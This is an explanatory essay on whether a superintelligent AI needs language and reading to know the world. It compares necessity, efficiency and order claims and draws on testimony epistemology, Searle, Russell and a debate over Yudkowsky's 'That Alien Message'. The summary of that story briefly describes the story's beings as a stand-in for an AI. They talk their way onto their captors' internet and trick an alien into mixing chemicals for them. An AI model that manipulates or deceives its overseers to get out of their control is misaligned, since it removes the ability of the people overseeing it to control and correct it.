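# Must a Superintelligent AI Learn Language and Reading to Understand the World?

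## What the claim says and the terms it uses

People get most of their knowledge of the world from other people. Someone who has never been to Peru or seen a bacterium still knows a fair amount about both, because others have talked and written about them. Philosophers call this testimony. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) write in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* that it is "largely because of language that our knowledge far exceeds our personal experiences". Some researchers argue that if a person needs language to know much beyond their own surroundings, a machine that is to know more than any person must need it too. They conclude that the machine must also learn to read, since people have put so much of what they know into writing.

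In this claim, a superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms large organizations of people, not only individuals, across a very broad range of cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes it in roughly this way. The comparison with organizations matters because they keep much of what they know in manuals, files and correspondence, and a machine that never used text would have to match all of that knowledge in some other way.

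Hardly anyone doubts the premise about people. The trouble is in the conclusion, which can mean at least three different things.

### Three claims that sound alike

Lupyan and colleagues mention the chemical structure of water, which consists of hydrogen and oxygen, as something people ordinarily learn from language, whereas nobody needs language to learn that water is wet. In this report, a "language-free system" is a hypothetical AI system with cameras, robot arms and a well-stocked laboratory, which its developers have trained without any human text, speech or captions.

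The *necessity claim* is that an AI could not gain general knowledge of the world without human language. It implies that the system in the laboratory would never discover hydrogen and oxygen, or would learn only scattered facts of that kind, however long it experimented.

On the *efficiency claim*, the system could come to understand the world without language or reading. It might pass a current through water, collect two gases, and work out over many trials what they are. But this would take a great deal of time and equipment, when it could learn the same thing from one sentence in a textbook.

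The *order claim* is that a system must learn language first and then build its knowledge of the world on it. For example, the system would need the word "water", and many sentences about water, before it could learn much about water, even that it runs downhill.

It is tempting to treat the efficiency claim as a milder form of the necessity claim, so that evidence for the one counts a little towards the other. It doesn't work like that. The efficiency claim grants that a language-free system can learn about the world, which is exactly what the necessity claim denies. An experiment in which text makes learning a thousand times cheaper is good evidence for efficiency and leaves necessity where it was. (In practice a large enough gap in cost might come to much the same thing. A laboratory that needs ten thousand years to rediscover chemistry is not a serious competitor to a library.)

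The order claim is the strongest of these claims. If language has to come first, then it is necessary, but it could be necessary without coming first. A system might learn about liquids and falling objects by watching them, and need language only later, to learn about things it could never observe.

### Language without reading

The conclusion is usually that a superintelligence must learn to read, but the argument for it is about language, which people can learn without reading. Writing appeared about 5,000 years ago, according to Pueyo's *Most Intelligence Is Search*. Long before that, people told one another which plants were poisonous. Children learn to speak years before they learn to read. So one could accept that a superintelligence needs language but deny that it needs to read, since it might learn from recorded speech instead.

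Most of today's AI systems learn mainly from written text from the start, and speech, if they handle it at all, is usually an addition. For them, learning language and learning from written material are nearly the same process, which is probably one reason people treat the two as the same.

### How the machines learn

A language model is a neural network that developers train mainly to predict the next piece of text, a piece being a word or part of one. The network is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every piece that might come next. The program then computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the piece that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for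 a probability of one in a hundred. The program adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, then moves on to the next stretch. As Lupyan and colleagues point out, learning that "morning" often follows "Good" takes little more than counting. But when the text is a medical case report, the penalty falls faster for a network whose weights capture something about illness, so training builds facts about the world into the weights. Developers then train the model on a much smaller set of worked examples, which show it, for instance, what it means to summarize a document.

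All of this is *text training*, as distinct from *reading in use*, which happens after training. Suppose a lawyer gives a finished model a contract written yesterday and asks when it expires. The model takes the answer from the contract. Its weights don't change, so once the contract is removed from the input, the information is gone too, unless another part of the system has stored it.

"An AI must learn to read" could refer to training on text or to reading while in use. To read in use, a system must already know the language, which current models learn through text training. But the success of text training doesn't rule out a system that first learns about the world in some other way and learns to read later, as an additional skill.

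In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring actions become more likely. In a board game, the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and nobody has to explain any strategy. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, compares the method to operant conditioning in psychology, in which an animal repeats whatever brings it food. Kahn also notes that the person who trains the system sets the reward, so even a system that never encounters human language has some human input. Developers also routinely apply reinforcement learning to language models after text training, for example by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. The two camps therefore disagree more about where a system's knowledge should come from than about which technique to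 use.

The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round* defines a world model as an internal simulation that lets an AI agent predict the consequences of its actions. A robot with a world model can compare two ways of moving a cup, predict that one would end with the cup on the floor, and choose the other. It doesn't need any text about cups to do this. A system might learn a world model from video or from acting in the world. Lupyan and colleagues think it can also learn one from text, because a powerful enough network that has to predict what people write will end up modelling much of what they write about.

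### Who has held the claim, and in what form

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, gave an early version of the claim at a symposium in Teddington, England, which an MIT progress report by McCarthy and Minsky dates to November 1958. The resulting paper, *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959), proposed a program called the advice taker, whose behavior a person could improve just by making statements to it. The design followed the principle that a program that is to learn something "must first be capable of being told it".

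McCarthy's reasoning started from Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which improved with experience by adjusting how much weight it gave to features of a position and by remembering lost games and avoiding a repeat of them. McCarthy thought no such program could discover "the opposition", a principle about which player is placed to force the other to give way. A machine most likely needs a fairly simple way to represent an abstraction before it can discover it. A machine could instead try out arbitrary behaviors, in the form of nerve nets or low-level programs, and keep the good ones. But McCarthy objected that almost none of those behaviors would be interesting, and that a small change to a high-level idea doesn't correspond to a simple change in the net. Language was the only way he knew to express abstractions, so the program he proposed would reason in sentences.

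This differs from the similar-sounding necessity claim in two ways. First, the language McCarthy meant was a formal notation rather than a human language. It was probably part of the predicate calculus, in which logicians write statements such as "for every *x*, if *x* is a bird, *x* has wings". Second, and more importantly, being *capable* of being told something is a condition on how a machine represents ideas, not on where it gets them. A program that found the opposition by playing a million games against itself, and could state it in its own notation, would satisfy the principle without anyone having told it anything.

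McCarthy's working plan is closer to the order claim. Early versions of the advice taker would only accept instruction, and people might be able to tell it how to learn from experience only after that worked. The ultimate objective was for it to learn from experience as well as humans do, and instruction was the first step. Part of the argument is also out of date. The objection to nerve nets applies to trying out behaviors blindly, but modern training bases each correction to the weights on the error just made.

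Six decades later Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued for reading in particular. "Like humans, intellectually competent machines must be literate," he writes in *Language for Intelligent Machines* (2021). He reasons that people need literacy to be intellectually competent, and that societies could accumulate knowledge because they could record ideas in writing. To perform at that level, machines must therefore read, assess what they read, and write things worth keeping.

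Literacy in this sense means much more than training on text. Drexler held that the language models of 2021 lacked it, even though they had learned from vast amounts of text (about 300 billion words for OpenAI's GPT-3), because their output neither built nor communicated reliable knowledge. That judgment no longer holds, as Genewein and colleagues can now list, among the results of AI runs, a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time. The distinction between literacy and text training is still useful, and it also shows that half of Drexler's requirement concerns what a machine contributes. A system could know a great deal about the world without having written anything of lasting value.

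Drexler proposes that machines store and exchange knowledge in networks of numerical vectors rather than in English. A vector can stand for any word and for much that has no word, and a network of links can represent any grammatical structure and other structures too. Together they can, in principle, express strictly more than a natural language, though Drexler says that showing a practical advantage takes a much longer argument. A good part of the content would still be translated from human writing. The claim is therefore mainly that machines need what people have written, and only incidentally that they need to think in human language.

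Lupyan and colleagues, two cognitive scientists and a philosopher, are closer to the efficiency claim. They argue that a vocabulary is a stock of abstractions that earlier generations worked out, and that these are far easier to learn than to reinvent. For example, very few people could invent a system of words for exact quantities, but children learn one along with the rest of their language. Lupyan and colleagues expect nonlinguistic data to be enough for an AI to develop the kinds of intelligence found in other animals, and probably better than language for most of them. They expect an AI without language to "struggle", though not necessarily fail, with more distinctively human abilities, such as reasoning by analogy or working out what someone else believes. The direct test, they say, would be to systematically compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data.

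The clearest current opponent of the claim is David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind and left to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Silver accepts that human data can teach a machine what humans know. In a post from the chipmaker NVIDIA, Silver calls this the "easier problem" and says researchers have largely solved it. Silver's objection is that a harder problem remains. According to Physics World, Silver told an audience in Heidelberg that giving a machine the knowledge people already have doesn't answer how it can learn to solve problems for itself. Someone could accept all of this and still think text is the most efficient way to bring a machine up to the limits of human knowledge. The dispute is over whether a machine has to learn from text, and whether doing so can take it beyond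 those limits.

Statements of Silver's position differ on how much human language he would leave out. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect future agents to learn "predominantly" from experience, which leaves room for some text. Two of the company's investors, Huang and Lin, go further in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. They describe a system with no initial training on human data and no imitation of people, and they include language among the inventions it might rediscover. This reverses the order claim, because knowledge of the world would come first and language would develop from it.

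## What has to be true for the conclusion to follow

The argument from people to machines looks like a single step, but it has at least four premises:

1. To be superintelligent, an AI needs a large body of knowledge about the world beyond its own surroundings.
2. People have recorded that knowledge in language.
3. No other source would give the AI that knowledge within the time and money available.
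4. To get the knowledge out of a text, the AI has to know the language of the text.

Therefore the AI has to learn a language. It has to *read* only if the record is in writing and recorded speech couldn't take its place.

Most people would grant that a superintelligence needs to know a lot and that much of it is in books. How much it needs depends on the job. A machine that only proves theorems doesn't need to know who became president in 2009, but one that is to outperform large organizations at nearly everything they do needs facts of this kind, because organizations deal with tax codes, customers and the history of their own projects. The premise about knowing the language is close to a truism. Marcus and Davis (2019), in *Rebooting AI*, point out that a search engine can find every page with the words "recipe" and "cardamom" without having any information that cardamom is a spice, which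 leaves the reading to the person who typed the query. But a system doesn't have to know the language before it starts on the text, since it could learn the language and the facts together.

Most of the dispute depends on the remaining premise, the one about other sources. Suppose an average fact takes *t* units of effort to get from text and *c* to get in some other way, and that learning the language takes *L*, once. Then *n* facts take *L* + *nt* by reading and *nc* without it, so reading takes less effort as soon as *n* is greater than *L*/(*c* − *t*). If learning the language takes as much effort as reading a million facts, and an experiment takes 101 times as much as reading its result, then learning the language saves effort after 10,000 facts. A system with general knowledge needs far more facts than that, although a furnace controller will never need so many.

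The efficiency claim requires only that inequality and the premises that the knowledge is useful and that people have recorded it. The necessity claim also requires showing either that learning without language would take more resources than anyone could spend, or that no amount of resources would make some of the knowledge available without language. The first would establish only a practical necessity, which could disappear as robots and laboratories get cheaper, while the second would establish a strict and permanent one.

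Even the strict version isn't enough for the order claim. That claim also requires that a system can't learn even simple things without language, and that it can learn a language while knowing nothing about the world. Neither assumption is on the list, and people who move from "an AI needs language" to "language comes first" rarely argue for them.

### How much people take on others' word

Most philosophers who have studied how far human knowledge depends on testimony think it depends on it heavily. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, reports broad agreement that testimony is perhaps the only way to get knowledge as deep and wide as people usually credit themselves with. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* quotes the philosopher C. A. J. Coady's list of things that many people have never looked into for themselves, including the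 birth of a baby, the circulation of the blood, the geography of the world, the distance of the stars and any fair sample of the laws of the land.

People rely on testimony for the things on Coady's list for different reasons, though, and only some of those reasons would apply to a machine. A camera could show a machine a birth, and an instrument could show it blood moving through a vessel. It is much less clear what instrument would show it the laws of the land.

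As that older entry notes, a chain of people telling one another something has to end in somebody who knows it by another route, such as seeing it. So for everything true in a library that its writers really knew, someone once found it out without being told. Another source therefore existed, which seems to rule out strict necessity, but it was available to someone who was in the right place at the right time and who usually relied on a great deal of other testimony to make sense of what they saw.

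The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that people can pass on knowledge they don't have themselves. In her example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a teacher called Stella has read the textbooks and teaches that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, but her creationist beliefs prevent her from accepting it. Lackey holds that Stella's pupils can still come to know it from her. Many philosophers disagree and hold that testimony can only pass on what the speaker knows. If Lackey is right, it matters little whether a text reached a machine through a chain of people who understood it.

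It may matter whether the machine has any reason to trust the text. In another of Lackey's cases, a person sees aliens drop a notebook and reads in it, in what appears to be English, that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The reader has no evidence for or against the report, and believing it seems irrational. *Reductionists* conclude that a hearer always needs independent reasons to think a speaker reliable. Coady objects, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, that nobody has the time or resources to check enough of history, medicine and biology to get such reasons. James Van Cleve replies, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, that he has checked thousands of small reports, such as where to find the beer or the restroom, and that what counts is the share that proved correct. Lackey doubts that such checks justify trusting very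 different kinds of reports, because people who report on ancient Greece are a different sort of witness from people who report on the next room.

Lackey takes a middle position, on which the hearer needs some independent reasons, though weaker ones than reductionists require, and the speaker must in fact be reliable. On both her view and the reductionists', knowledge from text rests partly on knowledge from elsewhere. This counts against the order claim, at least if "knowledge" means justified belief. An engineer who only wants a system to predict well may not care whether its beliefs are justified.

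Testimony can also be nonverbal. Lackey's *Testimonial knowledge* counts nods and pointing as well as statements. A machine could therefore depend on people for much of what it knows and still get some of that knowledge without language, for example from a technician who points at the right valve.

### What could take the place of text

Text is easiest to replace as a source of knowledge about laws of nature, because the laws hold everywhere and the evidence for them doesn't go away. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the density of copper as 8.92 grams per cubic centimeter. Anyone with some copper, a balance and a jug of water could still measure it if every book were lost.

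Russell nevertheless thinks it "simply impractical" to expect a machine to rediscover human knowledge from raw sensory data, and his best example is from physics. In September 2015 the LIGO detectors picked up a gravitational wave from two merging black holes. The researchers recognized it because they had already calculated its shape from Einstein's general theory of relativity. Russell argues that no learner could go from everything people have ever sensed to a hypothesis about what was on the LIGO screens in a single calculation, even though the the achievement can be described that way. The physicists combined their data with earlier knowledge, which earlier physicists had gained with the help of still earlier knowledge. Each generation had only the books and papers of the last one, since the original experiences were lost when the people who had them died.

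The example strongly supports the claim that discovery is cumulative, but gives weaker support to the claim that knowledge has to accumulate in human language. Physicists need books because they can't inherit one another's memories, whereas a machine can keep its own results for as long as its owners maintain it, or copy them into another machine in any workable format. It does need a way to form new concepts. Russell describes a robot that watches people play backgammon and notices that players sometimes move three or four pieces instead of one or two, always after a roll such as 2-2 or 5-5. If its program can define a new term for two equal dice, it can state the rule far more briefly, and it has discovered "doubles" without hearing the word. In 2019 programs could do this in fairly simple cases, but in a complex theory the number of candidate concepts becomes enormous. Lacking text therefore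 makes laws of nature harder to discover, perhaps too hard in practice, but doesn't rule out discovering them. How far an ideal reasoner could get by observation alone is a separate question.

Particular past events are different, because nobody can repeat them. Some leave physical traces that make a witness unnecessary. Physicists learned from such traces about the merger that LIGO detected, which happened about 1.4 billion years ago. Non-verbal records of recent events are also growing. Russell writes that satellites already photograph the entire Earth about once a day, at about fifty centimeters per pixel, which is enough to show every house, car and cow.

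But many events have left only words behind. The code of Ur-Nammu, one of Russell's examples of factual knowledge, set out punishments for various crimes in ancient Mesopotamia. Someone who couldn't read it could examine the clay and estimate its age, but wouldn't learn what the punishments were. Russell also imagines a machine that reads every available document up to the end of 1973 and works out how the impeachment process against President Nixon would probably end. A satellite archive wouldn't help with that, and the White House tapes, the best-known record of the affair that isn't a document, are recordings of people talking. In cases like these, the premise about other sources is true in its strict form, because no amount of money could provide a source other than words.

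The philosopher John Searle argues in *Human Social Reality and Language* (2012) that words create institutional facts, such as who owns a house or what a banknote is worth. A knife cuts because of its physical structure, but a twenty-euro note buys lunch only because people collectively accept it as money. Searle's original formula is "X counts as Y in context C". For example, this piece of paper counts as money in the euro area. The formula can also be applied to its own results. Certain noises count as an English sentence, saying the sentence counts as a promise, the promise counts as a contract, and the contract may count as getting married.

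In some cases there is hardly an X at all. Most money, for example, exists only as records that banks keep as magnetic traces on disks. Searle concludes that institutions come from a special kind of speech act, the *declaration*, which makes something true by representing it as true, as in "The meeting is adjourned." He thinks a tribe could easily have a language without money, property or government, but could not have those without a language.

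If Searle is right, people who have money must have language, but it doesn't follow that an observer needs language to find out about their money. A machine behind a shop counter could watch customers hand over paper and leave with bread, and soon predict which paper the shop would accept. Searle allows that a group can make Sally the boss just by never deciding anything without her, though he insists that they still represent her as the boss. Colin McGinn goes further, in a passage that Tieffenbach quotes, and asks why it isn't enough for people to regard and use things as money, without anyone saying so. To the extent that McGinn is right, more of an institution is visible in what people do.

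Behavior is a more limited guide to law. Smith (2003), in *John Searle*, retells the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocer who carts potatoes to her house and leaves them there. A camera could record the delivery but not her debt to the grocer, which exists only because of the institutions around the delivery. The machine might work out the debt from many similar deliveries and the payments that followed. But Searle points out that a person can create an obligation today to do something many years from now, and there may be nothing to see until then. The same goes for a statute that nobody has yet broken and a contract clause that nobody has yet invoked. In these cases the text both records the fact and is a large part of what makes it a fact. A system that couldn't read the clause or ask anyone about it would have no way to learn it.

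McGinn, in The New York Review of Books, contrasts institutions with beliefs, desires and pains. People can have these states without having any concept of them, and nobody has to declare that they exist. So these states should show up in behavior, and to some extent they do. In the getAbstract interview *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, Russell calls behavior the primary source of information about human preferences. He counts speech and the historical record as behavior, and the only other plausible source he can think of is neuroscience, such as brain scans of a patient who can't move or speak.

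Without speech, a watcher has a harder problem, because an action depends on a belief and a desire together. A woman who leaves home with an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sun and want shade, or be returning it to a friend. Long observation would rule out some of these explanations, but asking her would settle the matter if she answered honestly. Some beliefs also hardly affect behavior except when people state them. It is hard to imagine what a person would do differently from day to day because they thought the graviton had no mass. Brain scans might one day provide some of the missing evidence for living people. For the dead, the best evidence is usually what they wrote, and it is often the only evidence.

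The best defense of strict necessity therefore rests on history, law and what other people think. That makes it largely a claim about knowledge of people. A system could lack nearly all of that knowledge and still know a great deal of chemistry, though it would be bad at practicing law.

### Words as the results of earlier searches

The best positive argument for language, from Lupyan and colleagues, is that a vocabulary gives learners good abstractions they would otherwise have to search for. This argument has little to do with individual facts.

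The search for useful categories is hard because useless ones vastly outnumber them. A hundred objects can form 2¹⁰⁰ different collections, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and very few of those would be useful. Russell illustrates the difference by comparing copper, which is a collection of atoms, with "arglebarglium", his name for an equally large collection of atoms picked at random from all over the universe. There are laws about copper's conductivity, its melting point and the compounds it forms, but there is essentially nothing to say about arglebarglium. A creature whose words were all like "arglebarglium" would never notice the regularities it needed to predict anything. A child who learns the word "copper" gets one of the few useful categories without having to search for it.

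The same applies to theories and actions. Newton could work with mass and acceleration because Galileo and others had already developed those concepts, and Rutherford could describe the atom because earlier physicists had identified the electron. "Buying a plane ticket" names an activity that may involve millions of small movements, yet a person can plan it as a single step. Russell notes that in 1910, getting a seat on a plane would have taken research, letters and negotiations with aviation pioneers.

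Lupyan and colleagues add that these categories are compressed, since a word is a short label for a pattern that would take long to describe. They also cite experiments that varied only the names and kept people's nonlinguistic experience the same. People learned the named categories more easily, so the advantage of a name is not just that it usually comes with more experience of the thing.

All this strongly supports the efficiency claim, and is probably the main reason to believe it, but it doesn't establish necessity. If an abstraction is easier to learn than to reinvent, then it can be reinvented, and people did invent every one of them at some point. Russell also remarks that image-recognition networks usually find useful intermediate features such as eyes, legs and stripes, even though their learning algorithms are very simple. A defender of necessity has to claim that a machine could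 do this for stripes but not for mass or money, and nothing in the argument so far supports that distinction.

The stock of inherited categories also has gaps and faults. Lupyan and colleagues describe what a language model learns as the world through human eyes. That view suits a machine meant to work with people, but it may not be the best way to divide up a protein or a plasma. Chemists once had the word "phlogiston" for a substance that doesn't exist. Russell expects that many useful actions have no name in any language because nobody has discovered them yet. A system that relied wholly on inherited categories would start with a huge advantage, then run into the same limits as the people who supplied them.

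### Human limits and quick learners

The philosophy of testimony concerns people, who live for about eighty years, see through one pair of eyes and can't copy their memories. Perhaps people need language because of those limits, and a machine without them wouldn't need it. Coady's point about checking is explicitly about time and resources, and a machine may have far more of both. Russell estimates that it would take well over thirty million full-time employees to examine all the satellite images of the Earth, whereas computer vision could process them every day.

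This objection works well against practical necessity but much less well against strict necessity, because a million cameras can't show a machine the punishments of Ur-Nammu any more than two eyes can. It also does little against the efficiency claim, since whatever speeds up a machine's observation also speeds up its reading. Russell estimates that it would take two hundred thousand people, reading full-time, to keep up with what the world now prints, and he expects a machine with basic reading skills to get through everything ever written "by lunchtime". Experiments don't speed up in the same way, because a faster processor won't make a crystal grow sooner or a drug trial end earlier. So as machines get faster, the gap between reading a result and obtaining it by experiment may well widen.

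Another objection is that the ability to read could be a result of superintelligence rather than a cause of it. Any superintelligence could surely learn to read quickly. Nearly all chemistry professors can use a telephone, but nobody thinks that is how they learned chemistry. Similarly, even if every superintelligent AI can read, it may not have needed to learn reading to become superintelligent.

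A system that can't yet read may not qualify as superintelligent. If the standard is to outperform large organizations across a very broad range of tasks, a system that excels at physics but can't read a contract falls short. It might learn to read in a week and meet the standard the week after. Reading would then be necessary, but it would come last, so the claim about order would be false.

How quickly such a system could learn language depends on what it can learn from. However intelligent it is, it can't connect the word "copper" with the metal if it has seen the metal but never encountered the word. It would need to watch people talk about things it could also observe, or have a large enough body of text. With either, its knowledge of physics should make learning the language easier, because it would already have many of the categories and would only need their names.

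### The circle between reading and knowledge

That last point matters because reading takes a surprising amount of prior knowledge. Marcus and Davis illustrate this with a scene from *Farmer Boy*, a children's book by Laura Ingalls Wilder. Nine-year-old Almanzo has found a wallet and asks a Mr. Thompson whether he has lost one. Mr. Thompson jumps, slaps a hand to his pocket and shouts that he has.

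To explain the slap, a reader has to know that people can drop things without noticing, that they often keep wallets in their pockets, that wallets hold money, which people care about, that people hurry to check when they suddenly doubt something important, and that you can feel from the outside whether a pocket is empty. Wilder mentions none of this. Skilled writers leave out what they expect readers to know, because including it would make the story tedious.

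Russell argues that reading requires knowledge, and knowledge largely comes from reading. In his account, systems that tried to learn from easy texts and move on to harder ones tended to get worse, because mistakes in reading produced false beliefs, which produced more mistakes. His example is NELL (Never-Ending Language Learning), a program at Carnegie Mellon University that gathered over 120 million beliefs from English web pages between 2010 and 2018. It had confidence in only 3 percent of them, or about 3.6 million. The rest included the beliefs that Nepal is also known as the United States and that "value" is an agricultural product. Human experts regularly had to clear out the nonsense.

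Errors can compound from one text to the next. Suppose an inference needs five background facts, as the one about Mr. Thompson's pocket does, and that each fact the system has stored has a 90 percent chance of being right, independently of the others. Then all five are right about 59 percent of the time. If the system reads the next text using facts that are each only 59 percent likely to be right, the figure drops to about 7 percent. If it starts with facts that are 99 percent likely to be right, the figure falls more slowly, to 95 percent and then 78. On this crude model, any accuracy short of perfect gets worse with each round unless something corrects the errors, such as comparing many texts on the same subject or observing the world directly.

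Marcus and Davis thought the circle was a nearly decisive objection to the machines of their day. They wrote that computers couldn't read because they lacked even a basic understanding of how the world works, and that deep learning wouldn't solve the problem. That prediction failed, and language models have since escaped the circle by learning language and background knowledge together. Russell was more hopeful even in 2019. He thought the basic process was sound, because a program that knows enough facts can tell which of them a new sentence expresses, learn from the sentence a new way to express that fact, and use the new wording to recognize further facts.

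Children get into the circle somehow, so it doesn't show that machines can't read. Tomoji Shogenji, as described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that a child learns what people's words mean by hearing them in situations the child can also observe, and that the same observations are evidence that what people say is usually true. A machine that got in this way would know something about the world before it could read a sentence.

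## How much an ideal reasoner could learn by watching

Russell's doubts about learning from raw sensory data concern real machines with limited computing power. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the boldest case for what an ideal machine could learn. In *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story with a moral, he writes that by the third frame of a falling apple, a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. The theory would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", though the superintelligence might still find Newton's theory more likely. He adds that it might guess Einstein's theory from a single frame if that frame showed how a blade of grass bends.

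The story puts people in the machine's place. On an Earth where people as intelligent as Einstein are common, stars start to brighten and dim, one each second. The flickers form a grid of 512 by 256 cells with 32 binary digits in each, or about 4.2 million digits in all, as much data as a small photograph. Ten years later a second grid arrives. Physicists work out that the grids are pictures of a world with five dimensions of space. To guard against theories that only fit existing data, they show bright students the first 32 rows of a grid and check how well the students' models predict the other 224. They have to make a major revision after the third grid, because it is the first to show how motion changes. By the fifth, the pictures look almost exactly as they expected.

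These people later do more than watch. Later frames show the aliens trying to teach them the word for "rock". Eventually they talk their way onto the aliens' internet and read a handful of physics papers, from which they learn far more than the aliens had learned from their own experiments. They also trick an alien into mixing chemicals for them. They know a good deal of alien physics before they know a word of any alien language, which counts against the order claim, to the extent that fiction can be evidence. But they read the papers as soon as they can get them, so the story hardly supports doing without text.

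### What one bit can do

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can deduce from a finite amount of data, but thinks human scientists are nowhere near it. The limit is measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) illustrates this with the game Twenty Questions, in which each well-designed question yields one bit, so 20 of them can pick out one item among 2²⁰, or about a million.

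No yes-or-no question can do better than that on average. Suppose the answer will be yes with probability *p*. A yes rules out possibilities with a total probability of 1 − *p*, and a no rules out possibilities with a total probability of *p*. The average amount ruled out is therefore *p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of one half only when *p* is one half. A question whose answer you can almost always predict rules out very little on average, though a lucky guess can rule out much more. If someone picks a number from 1 to 100 at random and you ask whether it's 7, a yes rules out the other 99 numbers, but the answer will be no 99 times out of 100, so the question rules out only about 2 percent on average.

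It takes about 33 bits to single out one person among 8 billion, since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. A computer uses more than that to store five letters. But the bits have to help distinguish that person from everyone else. The day of the year on which the person was born gives about 8.5 bits, and their sex gives about one. If you already know that the person's first name is Maria, though, learning that she is a woman adds almost nothing. A year of video from an empty parking lot in the wrong city could fill many disks without ruling anyone out. Yudkowsky himself holds that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

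A reasoner looking for the laws of physics has no list of candidates to start from, so it has to decide which hypotheses to consider and how much to believe each one at the start. Solomonoff induction, named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, does this mechanically. It considers every computer program that could print out the data and gives a program *L* bits long a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. As data come in, it discards every program that printed something different and predicts what comes next from the remaining programs, in proportion to their weights. A theory whose program is 100 bits longer than its rival's therefore starts out 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely, and needs about 100 bits of evidence in its favor to catch up.

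Nobody can build such a reasoner, because it would need infinite computing power. Yudkowsky uses it only to show the upper limit on what observation can teach, and that limit does seem high. One reader who defended him guessed that general relativity would take less than a kilobyte to write down, while an image can supply a couple of megabytes.

### Two falling apples

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied in 2023 that most of those 16 million bits are useless for the purpose. Once 20 frames have shown an apple speeding up at a constant rate, the 21st adds almost nothing. A 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with the lens cap on is hardly more informative than a toy camera.

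titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that three frames would put Newton's law of gravity near the top of the machine's list. That is stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote about general relativity, but titotal has a reason for reading it that way. A monkey at a typewriter could produce the right equations, and nobody would say that it had deduced them from anything.

A falling apple turns out to be poor evidence for Newton. His law says that all masses attract one another, so two apples that fall side by side should drift together. For two apples of 0.1 kilograms each, half a meter apart, the force is

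*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1)/0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

Gravity accelerates each apple toward the other at about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ meters per second squared, so in ten seconds each moves ½*at*², or about 1.3 nanometers. (titotal's figure for the acceleration is ten times too low, but the conclusion is the same.) If each pixel of the webcam covers a millimeter, the apple moves about a millionth of a pixel. Over three frames at 30 per second, which last a fifteenth of a second, each apple would move about a thousandth of the radius of a hydrogen atom. titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, which is more than seven billion times the gravitational pull of the other apple.

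The webcam shows two masses that don't seem to attract each other. To reconcile this with Newton's law, the machine would have to suppose that something outside the picture, about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than an apple, is pulling them both down. It could just as well suppose that the ground exerts a constant force on everything, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. All these hypotheses predict the same next frame. Even if the machine assumed that masses attract each other, nothing in the video would show whether the attraction weakens with the square of the distance, with the cube, or not at all.

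General relativity is even harder to infer, because around the Sun its predictions differ only slightly from Newton's. Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds a century (roughly a hundredth of a degree) more than Newton's theory can explain, and astronomers needed centuries of telescope records to detect this. Starlight that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, and they needed a solar eclipse to measure it. titotal opens the post with pictures of an apple and some grass, and invites readers to consider how a machine might deduce general relativity from them. Near the end, titotal reveals that both pictures came from graphics software that contained neither theory of gravity.

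One good objection from readers was that titotal treats Newton's theory as the default and accepts general relativity only if there is evidence for it. An inverse-square law fits both theories, and Solomonoff's measure depends on how short a theory is, not on how hard it is to calculate with. General relativity is very hard to calculate with, but its central equation is short, and a mind that had spent a long time on curved geometry might regard flat space as the odd special case. titotal partly agreed, replying that general relativity may well have been the simplest theory available given everything Einstein already knew about light and electromagnetism, but that a machine that has only watched an apple lacks that knowledge.

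Other readers looked for evidence beyond the fall itself. Apples and grass depend on chemistry, which a purely Newtonian world probably couldn't support. Color fringes at the edges of objects show that the lens bends different colors by different amounts, and a reasoner might get from light to electromagnetism and from there to relativity, much as Einstein did. titotal answered that three color readings per pixel are far too few to reconstruct a spectrum. One reader pointed out that somebody must have made the computer graphics, so a reasoner could ask what kind of universe contains people who would make a picture of an apple. That argument is ingenious, but it relies more on the picture's existence than on anything in it.

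The hardest objection for Yudkowsky's side to answer is that a program that prints out the frames can't consist only of the laws of physics. It also has to describe a planet, an apple, a camera, and how light hitting the camera turns into numbers. All this takes far more bits than the laws do, and Solomonoff's method penalizes every bit equally. The best-scoring program might therefore combine slightly wrong physics with shorter code for drawing apples. One of Yudkowsky's defenders thought that a megabyte might cover the extra description, and that a gigabyte of video might then be enough data. That is much more than three frames, but a phone can record it in an afternoon.

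Taken literally, Yudkowsky's sentence is probably true, because an ideal reasoner of this kind considers every hypothesis a computer can express, including general relativity. But the machine can't do much with the theory, since three frames aren't enough to distinguish it from its many rivals.

### Bytes of sight and bytes of text

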